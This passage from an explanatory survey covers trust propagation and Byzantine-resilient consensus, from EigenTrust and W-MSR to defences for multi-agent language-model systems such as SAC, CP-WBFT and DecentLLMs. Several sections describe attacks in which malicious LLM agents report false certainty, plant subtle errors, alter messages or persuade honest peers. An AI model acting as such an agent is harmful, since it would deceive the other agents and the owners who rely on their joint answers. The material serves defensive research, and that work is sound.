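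### One score for everyone, or one for each node that asks

EigenTrust gives each node one global score, so all owners who use the scores to weigh the same claims reach the same verdict. That is useful for a joint action such as choosing between versions 2.2 and 2.3. But somebody has to choose the pre-trusted nodes on everyone's behalf, which is awkward in a network with no central authority. A global score can also be wrong for a particular node, because a supplier may serve every customer well except one.

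Kamvar and colleagues suggest blending the global scores with each node's own row of the trust matrix. With equal weights, A's trust in C is 0.225 and B's is 0.375, because B has had better experiences with C.

On Advogato, a community site for free-software developers, founder Raph Levien treated trust as a limited supply that flows through the network from a chosen node, the seed. Each node that receives trust keeps one unit, which makes it a member, and passes the rest to nodes it vouches for. Nodes farther from the seed have smaller capacities. Suppose the seed has nine units, keeps one and passes four to each of two nodes. Each of those keeps one and can pass on three. If an attacker fools one of them into vouching for him, at most three of his nodes can become members, no matter how many he has or how much they vouch for one another.

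Advogato drew one membership list from a common seed. If node 4 used itself as the seed, the same calculation would give it its own list, and nobody would have to agree on whom to pre-trust. But node 4 would then depend heavily on the few nodes it knows, and a bad judgement near the seed does more damage than one further out.

### Chains of opinions with room for uncertainty

Neither a trust weight nor a flow shows how much evidence lies behind it. Subjective logic, which Jøsang developed, replaces the single number with an opinion made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. Jøsang and Ismail convert a record of r good and s bad dealings as follows:

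b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Seven good dealings and one bad one give an opinion of (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Adding half the uncertainty to the belief gives 0.8, the same as the beta rating. A stranger gets (0, 0, 1).

If node 4 has opinion (b₁, d₁, u₁) of node 1's advice, and node 1 has opinion (b₂, d₂, u₂) of node 2, then node 4 discounts what it hears:

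b = b₁b₂, d = b₁d₂, u = d₁ + u₁ + b₁u₂

Suppose seven of node 1's eight past recommendations were good, and node 1 has had eight good dealings with node 2 and none bad, which gives it an opinion of (0.8, 0, 0.2) about node 2. Node 4's discounted opinion of node 2 is then (0.56, 0, 0.44), which is equivalent to only about two and a half good dealings. If node 1's advice were worthless, the discounted opinion would be pure uncertainty, and node 4 would have no reason to trust or distrust node 2.

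Node 3 disagrees, having had two good and six bad dealings with node 2, which give it an opinion of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Only half of node 3's eight recommendations were good, so discounting leaves node 4 with (0.08, 0.24, 0.68). Node 4 fuses the two opinions by turning each into counts, adding them and converting back, which gives about (0.51, 0.13, 0.36). The rating falls only from 0.78 to 0.69 because node 3's advice has a poor record. Like adding counts, fusion is valid only if the two sources are independent.

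### Why distrust does not spread like trust

Trust has an obvious meaning when it passes along a chain, but distrust does not. *Propagation of Trust and Distrust* (Guha, Kumar and colleagues, 2004) describes two ways to interpret it. Suppose node 4 distrusts node 7, and node 7 distrusts node 6. If node 4 distrusts node 7 because their aims conflict, node 4 may have reason to trust node 6 as the enemy of its enemy. If node 4 distrusts node 7 because node 7 has poor judgement, node 6 may be worse still, since even node 7 distrusts it.

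The first rule would help an attacker who controls both nodes, since node 7 could raise node 6's standing by denouncing it. When distrust travels around a loop, the rule can also produce the absurd result that a user distrusts himself. Negative numbers don't fit into EigenTrust, because a random visitor can't have a negative probability of moving to a node.

Guha and colleagues compared 81 ways to spread trust and distrust, using data from Epinions, a product-review site where users could mark one another as trusted or distrusted. The network had 131,829 users and 841,372 such marks, about 85% of them trust. The researchers hid one mark at a time and predicted it from the rest, 3,250 times for each method. They also measured errors on a balanced sample with equal numbers of the two marks, because always guessing "trust" is right 85% of the time on the full data. Their most accurate method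 gave these results with three treatments of distrust:

| Treatment of distrust | Errors, all marks | Errors, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Let it travel one step | 6.4% | 14.7% |
| Let it travel as far as trust | 7.9% | 18.0% |

With one-step distrust, a user takes warnings from people he has come to trust but ignores the opinions of people he distrusts. This improved results modestly, but the way scores were turned into a yes or no made a bigger difference. The best method looked at how the user had marked people with similar scores. Using a single cut-off based on the whole network instead raised errors on the balanced sample from 14.7% to 25.3%.

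The experiment tested whether a method can predict whom users say they trust, not whether those people deserve that trust. If a dishonest reviewer had fooled thousands of users, a perfect prediction would have reproduced their mistake. Researchers continued to look for a better rule. In *A Novel Approach to Propagating Distrust*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues still found it hard to make one both logically consistent and psychologically plausible.

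### Beliefs that travel over the same weights

Nodes can also use the trust matrix to revise what they believe. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple rule for this, in which each node replaces its belief with the weighted average of the beliefs of the nodes it trusts, and then repeats the step:

x(k + 1) = Cx(k)

where x(k) lists all the beliefs after k rounds. Suppose nodes A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a package is unsafe. After one round, A holds 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, B holds 0.5 and C, which trusts only A, holds 0.9. The beliefs keep swinging, but less each time, and all three approach 0.567.

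That number follows from the EigenTrust scores with a = 0, because 0.417 × 0.9 + 0.333 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.567. A node's score is therefore also its influence on what everyone ends up believing. Even if C alone tested the package, its evidence has a weight of only 0.25.

The beliefs converge on a single value if chains of trust lead from every node to every other and the nodes don't keep swapping beliefs in a cycle. Two nodes that each trust only the other swap beliefs forever, unless one of them keeps some weight on its own belief. Two groups that each trust only their own members settle on separate values. A node that trusts only itself eventually brings all the others to its belief if chains of trust lead from all of them to it.

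Each average lies between the beliefs that went into it, so no node can move outside the range of the starting beliefs. Language models only partly follow this rule. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that in simulated dialogues, agents built on DeepSeek V3 followed DeGroot's model closely, while those built on Mistral Large fitted it worst. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some model families leave the starting range. An owner who knows the trust matrix can therefore predict the outcome of a discussion better for some models than for others.

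Repeated averaging also makes it easy to count the same evidence more than once. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that learns from people's beliefs while each person treats its answers as an independent source. Each person's own belief then comes back to them in the system's answers, and they count it a second time.

### Trust weights learned between language models

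Owners could fill in the trust matrix by asking their models how much they trust each peer. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers match the models' behavior. They paired agents running on the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3) and built trust through three turns of friendly conversation, a prewritten friendly dialogue, or instructions that described an existing relationship. They then measured trust with an 18-item questionnaire, investment games with up to $100,000 at stake, and attempts to change the agent's answers to contentious questions.

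All the trust-building methods made the agents easier to persuade, even though the arguments were identical and the small talk had nothing to do with the question. Methods that raised trust on one kind of measure often had little effect on the others, or the opposite effect. With DeepSeek, friendly conversation made persuasion easier but reduced investments when the stakes were high. So a model's stated trust is a poor guide to how easily a peer can sway it, and a few pleasant messages can give a peer unearned influence.

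Records of past answers are a better basis for trust. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) gave models the history of their peers' answers and checked whether they could identify the most reliable peer. Most models did so over 90% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and leading models did so over 85% of the time on GPQA, a set of much harder science questions.

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, calculate the weights outside the agents. Each agent starts with a credibility score of, say, 0.5. After every question, a judge rates the team's answer with a reward r between −1 and 1 and estimates each agent's contribution to it. The new score is

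old score × (1 + η × contribution × r)

where η sets the speed of learning. With η = 0.1, an agent that contributed 0.6 of a completely wrong answer falls from 0.5 to 0.47, and after 20 such answers it is at about 0.15. A coordinating model then weighs the agents' answers by their scores.

The main test had two honest agents and three that tried to mislead them, all built on small models, with GPT-4o mini as judge. On grade-school mathematics, credibility scores raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 team from 65% to 75.5%. Ebrahimi and colleagues say that accuracy rose by 6 to 30 percentage points for every model and task, but their detailed results range from a loss of 7 points for Mistral on research questions to a gain of 51 for Llama 3.2. Majority voting did better than credibility scores on the mathematics, even though most of the agents were hostile. Some attackers had switched to the right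 answer during the discussion, and the judge was often wrong about who had contributed what.

The method depends heavily on that judge. When Llama 3.2 replaced GPT-4o mini as the judge, the Qwen team's accuracy fell by 54%. Ebrahimi and colleagues concede that a judge good enough for a hard task might as well do the task itself. The method also needs a central authority to act as judge and coordinator, which a network of agents with separate owners lacks.

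*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler record. A separate model flags suspect messages, and the system removes any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the latest 20 questions. In tests on four kinds of task, this removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. On one set of reasoning questions, an attack that altered messages in transit succeeded 90.3% of the time without the defence and 1.8% with it. An attack that planted subtle errors through an agent's instructions raised the error rate to 64.4%, and the defence reduced it to 41.5%, compared with 36.2% without an attack.

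These attackers misbehaved persistently, but an agent with three-quarters of its messages flagged would stay below the limit and keep its place. The record also depends on how accurately the model flags messages, so an attacker whose messages pass inspection never gets a bad record.

### Whether reliable nodes are good judges of others

EigenTrust assumes that good suppliers are also good judges of others. That may hold for ordinary users, but it failed against attackers in the simulation by Kamvar and colleagues. The spies were perfectly reliable suppliers and used the trust they earned to promote accomplices. EigenTrust never penalised them for this, because a node's score depends on how others rate it, not on whether its recommendations prove accurate.

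An honest node can also be better at one of the two abilities than the other. *Epistemic Context Learning* found that even small models can learn to recognise a reliable peer from its record, so a node that often gives wrong answers could still give good recommendations. Judging a single piece of reasoning is harder. Llama 3.2, which judged poorly in the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, was also weak at solving the problems itself. A node's reliability and judgement seem more likely to go together when it has to assess the work and not just count past successes.

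Guha and colleagues used the Epinions data to test another way to find good judges, a rule that never follows a chain of recommendations. If two users trust some of the same people, the rule predicts that each will also trust the other people on the other's list. On its own it made 15.9% errors on the balanced sample, against 16.2% for passing trust along chains, with distrust limited to one step in both cases. Agreement about third parties predicted trust about as well as trust in the recommender did, but it is much easier to fake. An attacker could copy an honest node's ratings and add an accomplice to the list, whereas a spy in the file-sharing network had to supply genuine files.

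The direct fix is to keep two records for each node, one for its own answers and one for its recommendations, as Jøsang does with functional and referral trust. The spies' referral ratings would then fall as other nodes discovered their accomplices' fake files. But evidence about recommendations builds up slowly, because node 4 learns whether node 1's advice was good only after dealing with the node that node 1 recommended. If that first dealing is installing version 2.4, node 1's referral rating falls only after the passwords have been stolen.

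## Judging the message instead of the sender

Trusting nodes with good records does not protect against spies like those in the file-sharing simulation, or against an honest node that repeats something false from a planted review. Each node could instead rate the messages it receives, dropping the worst even when they come from a trusted node and using the rest even when they come from strangers.

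### Dropping extreme numbers

Judging the message is easiest when the claims are numbers. Suppose all seven nodes receive one another's estimates of the probability that version 2.4 is unsafe. The honest nodes 1 to 5 start at 0.90, 0.85, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.80, while nodes 6 and 7 always send 0. Under DeGroot's repeated averaging, the honest nodes' estimates would eventually converge to 0 because nodes 6 and 7 never change theirs.

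LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a rule that prevents this, the Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced algorithm, or W-MSR. In each round, a node does the following:

1. It sorts the values it has received.
2. It discards the F largest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the smallest of those below its own value.
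3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and whatever remains.

With F = 2 and equal weights, the first round goes like this:

| Node | Before | Values it discards | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0, 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0, 0, 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0, 0, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0, 0, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0, 0, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.63 |

A plain average of all seven values would have put every node at 0.52. Under W-MSR the honest nodes have moved closer together and stayed within their original range of 0.50 to 0.90. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) explains why they can never leave that range. A node has at most F Byzantine neighbours, so any value outside the honest range is among the F largest or F smallest it receives, and the node discards it.

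The example also shows a drawback of the rule. Nodes 3, 4 and 5 threw out 0.85 and 0.90 along with the zeros, even though those two estimates came from the nodes that had run the package and watched it send out passwords. W-MSR treats extreme values as suspect, which makes sense for thermometers in the same room, but less so when a few nodes have evidence the others lack. The right answer here is 1, which lies outside the honest range, so averaging can't reach it.

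### Which networks reach agreement

Staying in range doesn't guarantee agreement. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight honest nodes in two groups of four. Each node is linked to every other node in its own group and to two nodes in the other. If one group starts at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, then with F = 2 every node discards the two values from the other group. The values never change, even though there is no attacker and every node has five neighbours.

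No node in the network has enough neighbours outside its own group. LeBlanc and colleagues define a network as r-robust if, for every two non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group. The eight-node network is not 3-robust. If it were, at least one node would have a third outside neighbour whose value it could not discard, and that node would start to pull its group towards the other.

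However, an attacker may control exactly that node, so LeBlanc and colleagues use a stricter condition, (F + 1, F + 1)-robustness. For every two such groups, either all members of one group have at least F + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least F + 1 nodes across both groups have that many neighbours outside their own group. If the network has at most F attackers and each sends the same value to all its neighbours, W-MSR is guaranteed to make the honest nodes' values converge exactly when this condition holds. The seven fully connected nodes meet it for F = 2, because the smaller of any two groups has at most three members, each with at least four neighbours outside the group.

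If the limit F instead applies to each node's neighbours, the necessary and sufficient conditions no longer match. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) lists (F + 1)-robustness as necessary. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) gives (2F + 1)-robustness as sufficient, even against Byzantine nodes that tell different neighbours different things, and notes that some 2F-robust networks fail. A fully connected network of n nodes is n/2-robust, rounded up, so one with seven nodes meets the sufficient condition only up to F = 1. Meeting it for F = 3 requires thirteen nodes.

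Owners may find these conditions hard to use. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) notes that checking a large network's robustness takes too much computation to be practical, and that somebody has to estimate the number of attackers first. In its simulation of a network where each node had three neighbours and two nodes were malicious, W-MSR did worse than a rule that keeps giving some weight to each node's own starting value.

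### Asking a model how sure it is

Most claims between AI agents are sentences, which can't be ordered from smallest to largest. To filter them, a node needs a number for each message, and the obvious candidate is the sender's confidence. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a voting protocol based on confidence, called CP-WBFT (confidence probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance), which obtains the number in one of two ways.

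The first is to prompt the model to solve the problem and then give its confidence from 0 to 1, with a description of what each range means. The second is to read the confidence from the long lists of numbers that the model's hidden layers compute in producing each word. Zheng and colleagues averaged these lists over all the words of an answer, compressed them from about 4,096 numbers to 256, and trained a simple classifier to tell correct answers from wrong ones. For Llama 3.1, the classifier was right 85% of the time on grade-school mathematics, 95% on safety questions, and 78% on commonsense questions, where it was also much worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

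When the network votes, each node first adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The network then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and counts supporters only to break a tie. If six nodes answer "40" with a confidence of 0.7 and one answers "35" with 0.9, the network chooses "35".

This is how CP-WBFT can work when six of seven nodes are faulty, the 85.7% that Zheng and colleagues report. One good node is enough if it is the most confident. A single liar could also decide the result by claiming the most confidence, but their test had no liars. In the runs that asked for confidence, the honest node was GPT-4o mini and the six faulty ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. All seven got the same prompt, which asked them to assess their confidence honestly. Zheng and colleagues used ten questions per task, picked because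 strong models tend to get them right and weak ones tend to get them wrong.

Even so, the faulty nodes were often right. In the fully connected network, the seven nodes averaged 70% on mathematics before they exchanged anything. If the honest node answered every question correctly, the faulty ones must have been right about 65% of the time. But in the runs that involved reading hidden layers, which used Llama 3.1 as the honest node and Llama 3 as the faulty ones, average accuracy began at exactly one in seven, as it would if only the honest node could answer the questions.

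The table gives the nodes' average accuracy, in per cent, before and after the exchange. In a star, six nodes are linked only to the central one.

| Network | Mathematics, asked | Mathematics, hidden layers | Safety, asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 70.0 → 90.0 | 14.3 → 100 | 25.7 → 30.0 |
| Star, honest centre | 61.4 → 100 | 14.3 → 100 | 21.4 → 42.9 |
| Random | 64.3 → 91.4 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 24.3 → 22.9 |
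| Layered | 65.7 → 78.6 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 30.0 → 35.7 |
| Tree | 58.6 → 72.9 | 14.3 → 57.1 | 20.0 → 8.6 |
| Chain | 70.0 → 81.4 | 14.3 → 42.9 | 31.4 → 31.4 |
| Star, faulty centre | 67.1 → 68.6 | 14.3 → 28.6 | 17.1 → 4.3 |

With hidden layers, the results on safety questions were identical to those on mathematics, and the network's final choice was right every time. The networks differed because of how many nodes could receive messages from the honest one. In a chain, an honest node in the middle can correct only its two neighbours, so three of the seven nodes, or 42.9%, are correct.

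Asking for confidence scores worked on mathematics, where the network chose correctly on 90% to 100% of questions, but not on safety, where it chose correctly on only 20% to 40%. The safety questions, such as how to kill someone in a video game, sounded dangerous but were harmless, and the right response was to answer them. Zheng and colleagues had run a pilot with the same models and questions but no confidence scores. In that pilot, the fully connected network's average accuracy on safety rose from 27.1% to 74.3%, so the confidence scores seem to have lowered accuracy on these questions.

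Hidden layers look harder to fake than a stated number, but reading them requires access to the sender's model. When every node has a different owner, the receiver would have to rely on the sender to report the reading, and an attacker could report anything.

### Scores that the receiver computes

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each node computes its own rating of every message it receives, a receiver-side score, instead of using a score from the sender. An attacker can still write a misleading answer, but it gains nothing by claiming to be certain.

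Each node first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. Every round then has four steps:

1. The node sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It scores each answer it receives. The scoring prompt tells the model to solve the problem independently and then judge the proposed answer.
3. Among the answers that score below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
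4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a new answer. The prompt tells it to prefer high scores but to keep its current answer if it believes that answer is correct.

Suppose node 5, which found the hidden script, scores its own answer and those of nodes 1 and 2 at 0.9, node 3's at 0.4, node 4's at 0.3 and the attackers' at 0.2 and 0.1. With F = 2, SAC makes node 5 discard only the two lowest-scoring answers, which are the attackers'. W-MSR had made it discard the answers from nodes 1 and 2 as well, because W-MSR trims both ends of the list.

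With n nodes and T rounds, the protocol makes n(1 + 2T) calls to a language model. Each node makes one call for its first answer and two in each round, since it can score all its neighbours in a single call. Seven nodes and six rounds take 91 calls, compared with seven if each node gave only its first answer.

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT when one node reports a false confidence. Most of their tests had four strong models, two weak ones and one attacker, with F = 3 to cover the attacker and the weak models. The attacker sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question and reported a confidence of 1.0. The table gives results for fully connected networks, and its last two columns show how often the majority of all seven final answers was right.

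| Test | Strong models before any exchange | CP-WBFT | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MATH problems (GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 81% | 43.0% | 80.0% |
| 30 commonsense items (GPT-5, GPT-4o) | 83% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500, all 500 problems (two Qwen models) | 68% | 47.2% | 74.4% |
| Five full commonsense benchmarks (two Qwen models) | 53% | 38.2% | 56.2% |
| HMMT-25, competition mathematics (GPT-5.6 Sol, three attackers) | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

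The gap between the protocols is large, and on the first two tests it was similar in two other network layouts. A single false claim of certainty was enough to ruin CP-WBFT. SAC's advantage over no protocol is much smaller. On the first two tests, the network did about as well as one strong model working alone. On HMMT-25, the four honest nodes had solved every problem before exchanging any messages, and SAC lowered their score by nearly 7 points. The main comparison also omits a plain majority vote over the first answers, which would have shown how much the other 84 calls helped.

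Weak models gained more, rising from 42% to 55% on MATH-500 in the fully connected network. This matters to owners who don't know whether their node is among the strong ones.

### Why SAC needs a less robust network

SAC requires only (F + 1)-robustness, while W-MSR's general guarantee requires (2F + 1)-robustness. For F = 3, seven fully connected nodes are enough for SAC, but W-MSR needs thirteen. W-MSR needs more because it can discard up to 2F values, F from each end, while SAC discards at most F. If every node in an r-robust network ignores up to k of its neighbours, the remaining network is still (r − k)-robust. Both conditions therefore leave a 1-robust network, in which at least one node can still reach all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

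In W-MSR, an open path can be used to prove agreement because each node must move some minimum distance towards every value it keeps. But a language model can read a correct answer and ignore it, so among language models an open path shows only that correct answers could spread.

Lee and colleagues prove two properties of SAC. The first is that a node keeps only answers that it scores at least as high as its lowest-scored answer from a reliable node. This doesn't guarantee that the scores are accurate. For example, a node that gives a wrong answer 0.9 and a correct one 0.3 can keep the wrong one and still satisfy the property.

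The second property is that some node can still reach all the others after filtering. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reliable nodes stay connected to one another, but that doesn't follow, because the node that reaches all the others could be an attacker. In a fully connected network of seven nodes, three of them Byzantine, with F = 3, a reliable node might give its lowest scores to its three reliable neighbours. It may then discard all three and keep only the attackers, and both properties can still hold.

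### Pooling the scores of several evaluators

In SAC, a node with poor judgement must rely on its own scores. DecentLLMs, Jo and Park's leaderless design, combines scores from many nodes. Worker nodes answer the question in parallel. Evaluator nodes then score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or its own logic, and send their scores to one another. The answer with the best combined score wins.

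Each evaluator combines the scores by computing their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' sets of five scores. With a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. One evaluator can move an average arbitrarily far by sending an extreme enough number, but can't do this to a median. In one example, eight honest evaluators gave the best answer totals between 66 and 100 out of 100, and a Byzantine evaluator gave it 0. The average is 79, while the geometric median gave a combined score of 88.2.

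Jo and Park then added Byzantine evaluators that gave full marks to a Byzantine worker and zero to the rest. The system chose a correct answer with up to six of these evaluators. With seven, it chose the Byzantine worker's answer, although eight of the fifteen evaluators were honest. One likely reason is that colluding evaluators all shift the result in exactly the same direction, while honest evaluators' disagreements about the five criteria partly cancel out. The ordinary median of the totals would have put the honest answer ahead, by 66 to 39.

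DecentLLMs answered 71% of 100 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 64% for a protocol in which a leader's answer needs two thirds of the votes and 50% for one in which it needs a majority. Jo and Park based the two leader figures on the assumption that the leader always proposes the worst answer that could still pass, and did not run those protocols for this comparison. With nine workers, that answer is the fourth best under the two-thirds rule and the fifth best under the majority rule. A leader with an average answer would fail some votes, and one with a good answer would score higher than these figures.

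Most of the evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, were also far stronger than the workers, which were small Qwen and Gemma models. Such evaluators might as well have answered the questions themselves, as might the judge in Ebrahimi and colleagues' credibility-scoring system. They still made mistakes. In the example above, a wrong answer scored 83.0 and came fourth, ahead of a correct one with 55.6. The design also needs a fixed list of evaluators with an honest majority, so the owners must decide whose judgement counts before anyone judges a message.

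### When a node cannot judge the answer

The main objection to all these methods for text is that a node can't filter out a wrong answer it can't recognize as wrong. Node 4 wrongly rates version 2.4 as safe, so it may score its own claim and the attackers' identical claims at 0.8, and the three correct "unsafe" claims at 0.3. With F = 2, it would discard two of the three correct claims and keep both of the attackers'. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident node may reject the neighbours that could have corrected it.

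The results suggest that this is a real concern. On the 100 MATH problems, the GPT-3.5 Turbo nodes each had four neighbours that were right about 80% of the time, but after six rounds the nodes' own accuracy had risen only from 26% to 34%.

The attacker in those tests was also easy to spot because it answered a different question. A plausible argument for a wrong answer is harder to score. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that a persuasive insider remained effective against existing Byzantine defences, though training the honest models on such attacks largely removed the effect.

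One reply is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Node 4 would never have found the hidden script alone, but if node 5 names the file and line, node 4 can open the file and check. This works only if messages include evidence, because a bare "unsafe" gives the receiver nothing to check. SAC makes little use of this advantage. Its scoring prompt has the model solve the problem before judging anyone else's answer, and its prompt for revising mathematics answers has it give only the result, so a node that can't solve the problem has little basis for judging the answers it receives.

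SAC never discards more than F answers, which helps a little. Node 4 still reads one of the three "unsafe" claims, and it might be the one that names the file.

When a node can't check the evidence, the sender's record becomes useful again. Node 4 may not understand the source code, but it has received six good answers and no bad ones from node 1. A node could therefore rely on its own scores where it is competent and on trust weights elsewhere. An attacker would then do best to earn a good record on questions that node 4 can check and lie on the others.

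## Inferring who is reliable from the claims themselves

A node may receive a claim it cannot check from a node it has never dealt with. If many nodes have answered many of the same questions, it can still estimate which ones are reliable from how often they agree. Each question has only one right answer, so independent nodes that are usually right will often give the same one, while a node that guesses agrees with the others only by chance. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) describes a demonstration by Nicholas Miller, who gave an imaginary exam candidate the real candidates' most common answer to each question. The imaginary candidate scored well above the real candidates' average.

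The method needs a history of questions, but nobody needs to have found out the right answers. From the seven one-word claims about version 2.4 alone, node 4 learns only how the nodes are divided.

### How much a vote should count when accuracy is known

Suppose first that everyone knows how accurate each node is, that nodes make their mistakes independently, and that "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely at the start. A node that is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favor of its answer by p/(1 − p). An accuracy of 90% multiplies them by 9, and one of 60% by only 1.5. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so the best possible rule is a vote in which each node has the weight

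w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley had proved it separately. One node with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20. It outvotes five nodes with 60% accuracy, whose combined weight is 2.03, but not six, whose combined weight is 2.43. If weights were proportional to accuracy, two nodes at 60% would outvote the one at 90%, which would give weak nodes too much influence.

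Weak nodes can still improve a group's decisions. In an example from Shapley and Grofman, two members of a group are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. A plain majority vote is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following one strong member alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time because it follows the strong members when they agree and the majority of the weak ones when they don't.

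A node that is right 50% of the time has a weight of zero. A node that is right 40% of the time has a negative weight, so its answer of "safe" counts as evidence for "unsafe". *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) extends the formula to questions with K possible answers, where the weight becomes ln((K − 1)p / (1 − p)). With four options, a node that is right 40% of the time has a positive weight because random guessing would be right only 25% of the time.

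### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Owners rarely know these accuracies, but they can recover them from agreement. Two nodes with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong. If a is the proportion of yes-or-no questions on which they agree, then

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Suppose nodes A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.64, where p is node A's accuracy, so A is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 60% for C.

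The square root also has a negative solution, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40%, that gives the same rates of agreement. Agreement on yes-or-no questions therefore reveals accuracy only if the owner assumes that the nodes are right more often than not. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that questions with three or more options remove this ambiguity if wrong answers are spread evenly and at least three sources do better or worse than guessing.

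Two nodes have only one agreement rate between them, which is not enough to determine their two unknown accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used two language models to classify code comments and started its estimates from 400 human-labelled comments.

### Estimating answers and reliabilities in turn

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for medical records where observers may disagree and nobody knows the patient's true condition. The method estimates the true answers from the observers' reliabilities, then the reliabilities from those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

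In a small constructed example, five nodes have judged four packages.

| Node | Package 1 | Package 2 | Package 3 | Package 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Q | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| R | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| S | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| T | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Each answer's starting probability is its share of the votes, which is 80% for the majority answer on the first three packages and 60% for "safe" on the fourth.

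In round 1, a node's reliability is the average probability of the answers it gave. Node P gets (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4)/4 = 0.70, and so does Q. Node R gets (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6)/4 = 0.60, as do S and T. The log-odds formula turns these into weights of 0.85 and 0.41. On package 4, "unsafe" now has a combined weight of 1.69 against 1.22 for "safe". A lead of d in combined weight gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which makes "unsafe" 62% likely. Round 2 repeats both steps with the new probabilities.

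| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of P and Q | | 70% | 82% |
| Reliability of R, S and T | | 60% | 57% |
| Majority answer on packages 1 to 3 | 80% | 89% | 97% |
| "Unsafe" on package 4 | 40% | 62% | 90% |

The method overturns the majority on package 4 because R, S and T have each once been the only node to disagree with the other four, while P and Q never have. But if the rounds continue, the estimated reliability of P and Q approaches 100%, and four packages are far too little evidence for that much confidence.

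Dawid and Skene's full version gives each observer a table of error rates instead of a single reliability, which helps when an observer makes one kind of error more often than another. Suppose a cautious observer calls 95% of malicious packages unsafe, but also 40% of harmless ones. Its "unsafe" answer multiplies the odds of danger by only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while its "safe" answer divides them by 0.60/0.05 = 12.

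### TruthFinder and claims that support one another

In 2007 Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu applied a similar loop to websites that contradict one another, in a method called TruthFinder. A site's trustworthiness t is the average confidence in its claims. The confidence in a claim is the probability that not all the sites making it are wrong:

1 − (1 − t₁)(1 − t₂)…(1 − tₙ)

Three sites with t = 0.8 give a confidence of 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992.

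TruthFinder also lets confidence in one claim affect confidence in related claims. For example, a claim that version 2.4 contacts an unknown server should raise confidence that it is unsafe and lower confidence that it is safe. Dawid and Skene's method, by contrast, needs a fixed list of answers and treats any two of them only as different.

A weakness of the basic formula is that every extra site raises the confidence in a claim. Ten sites that are each right only 30% of the time would give a claim a confidence of 0.97, although on a yes-or-no question their agreement should count against it. Because sites copy from one another, Yin and his co-authors added a damping factor. With a factor of 0.3, the three sites in the first example give a confidence of 0.81 instead of 0.992.

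### Tests with language models

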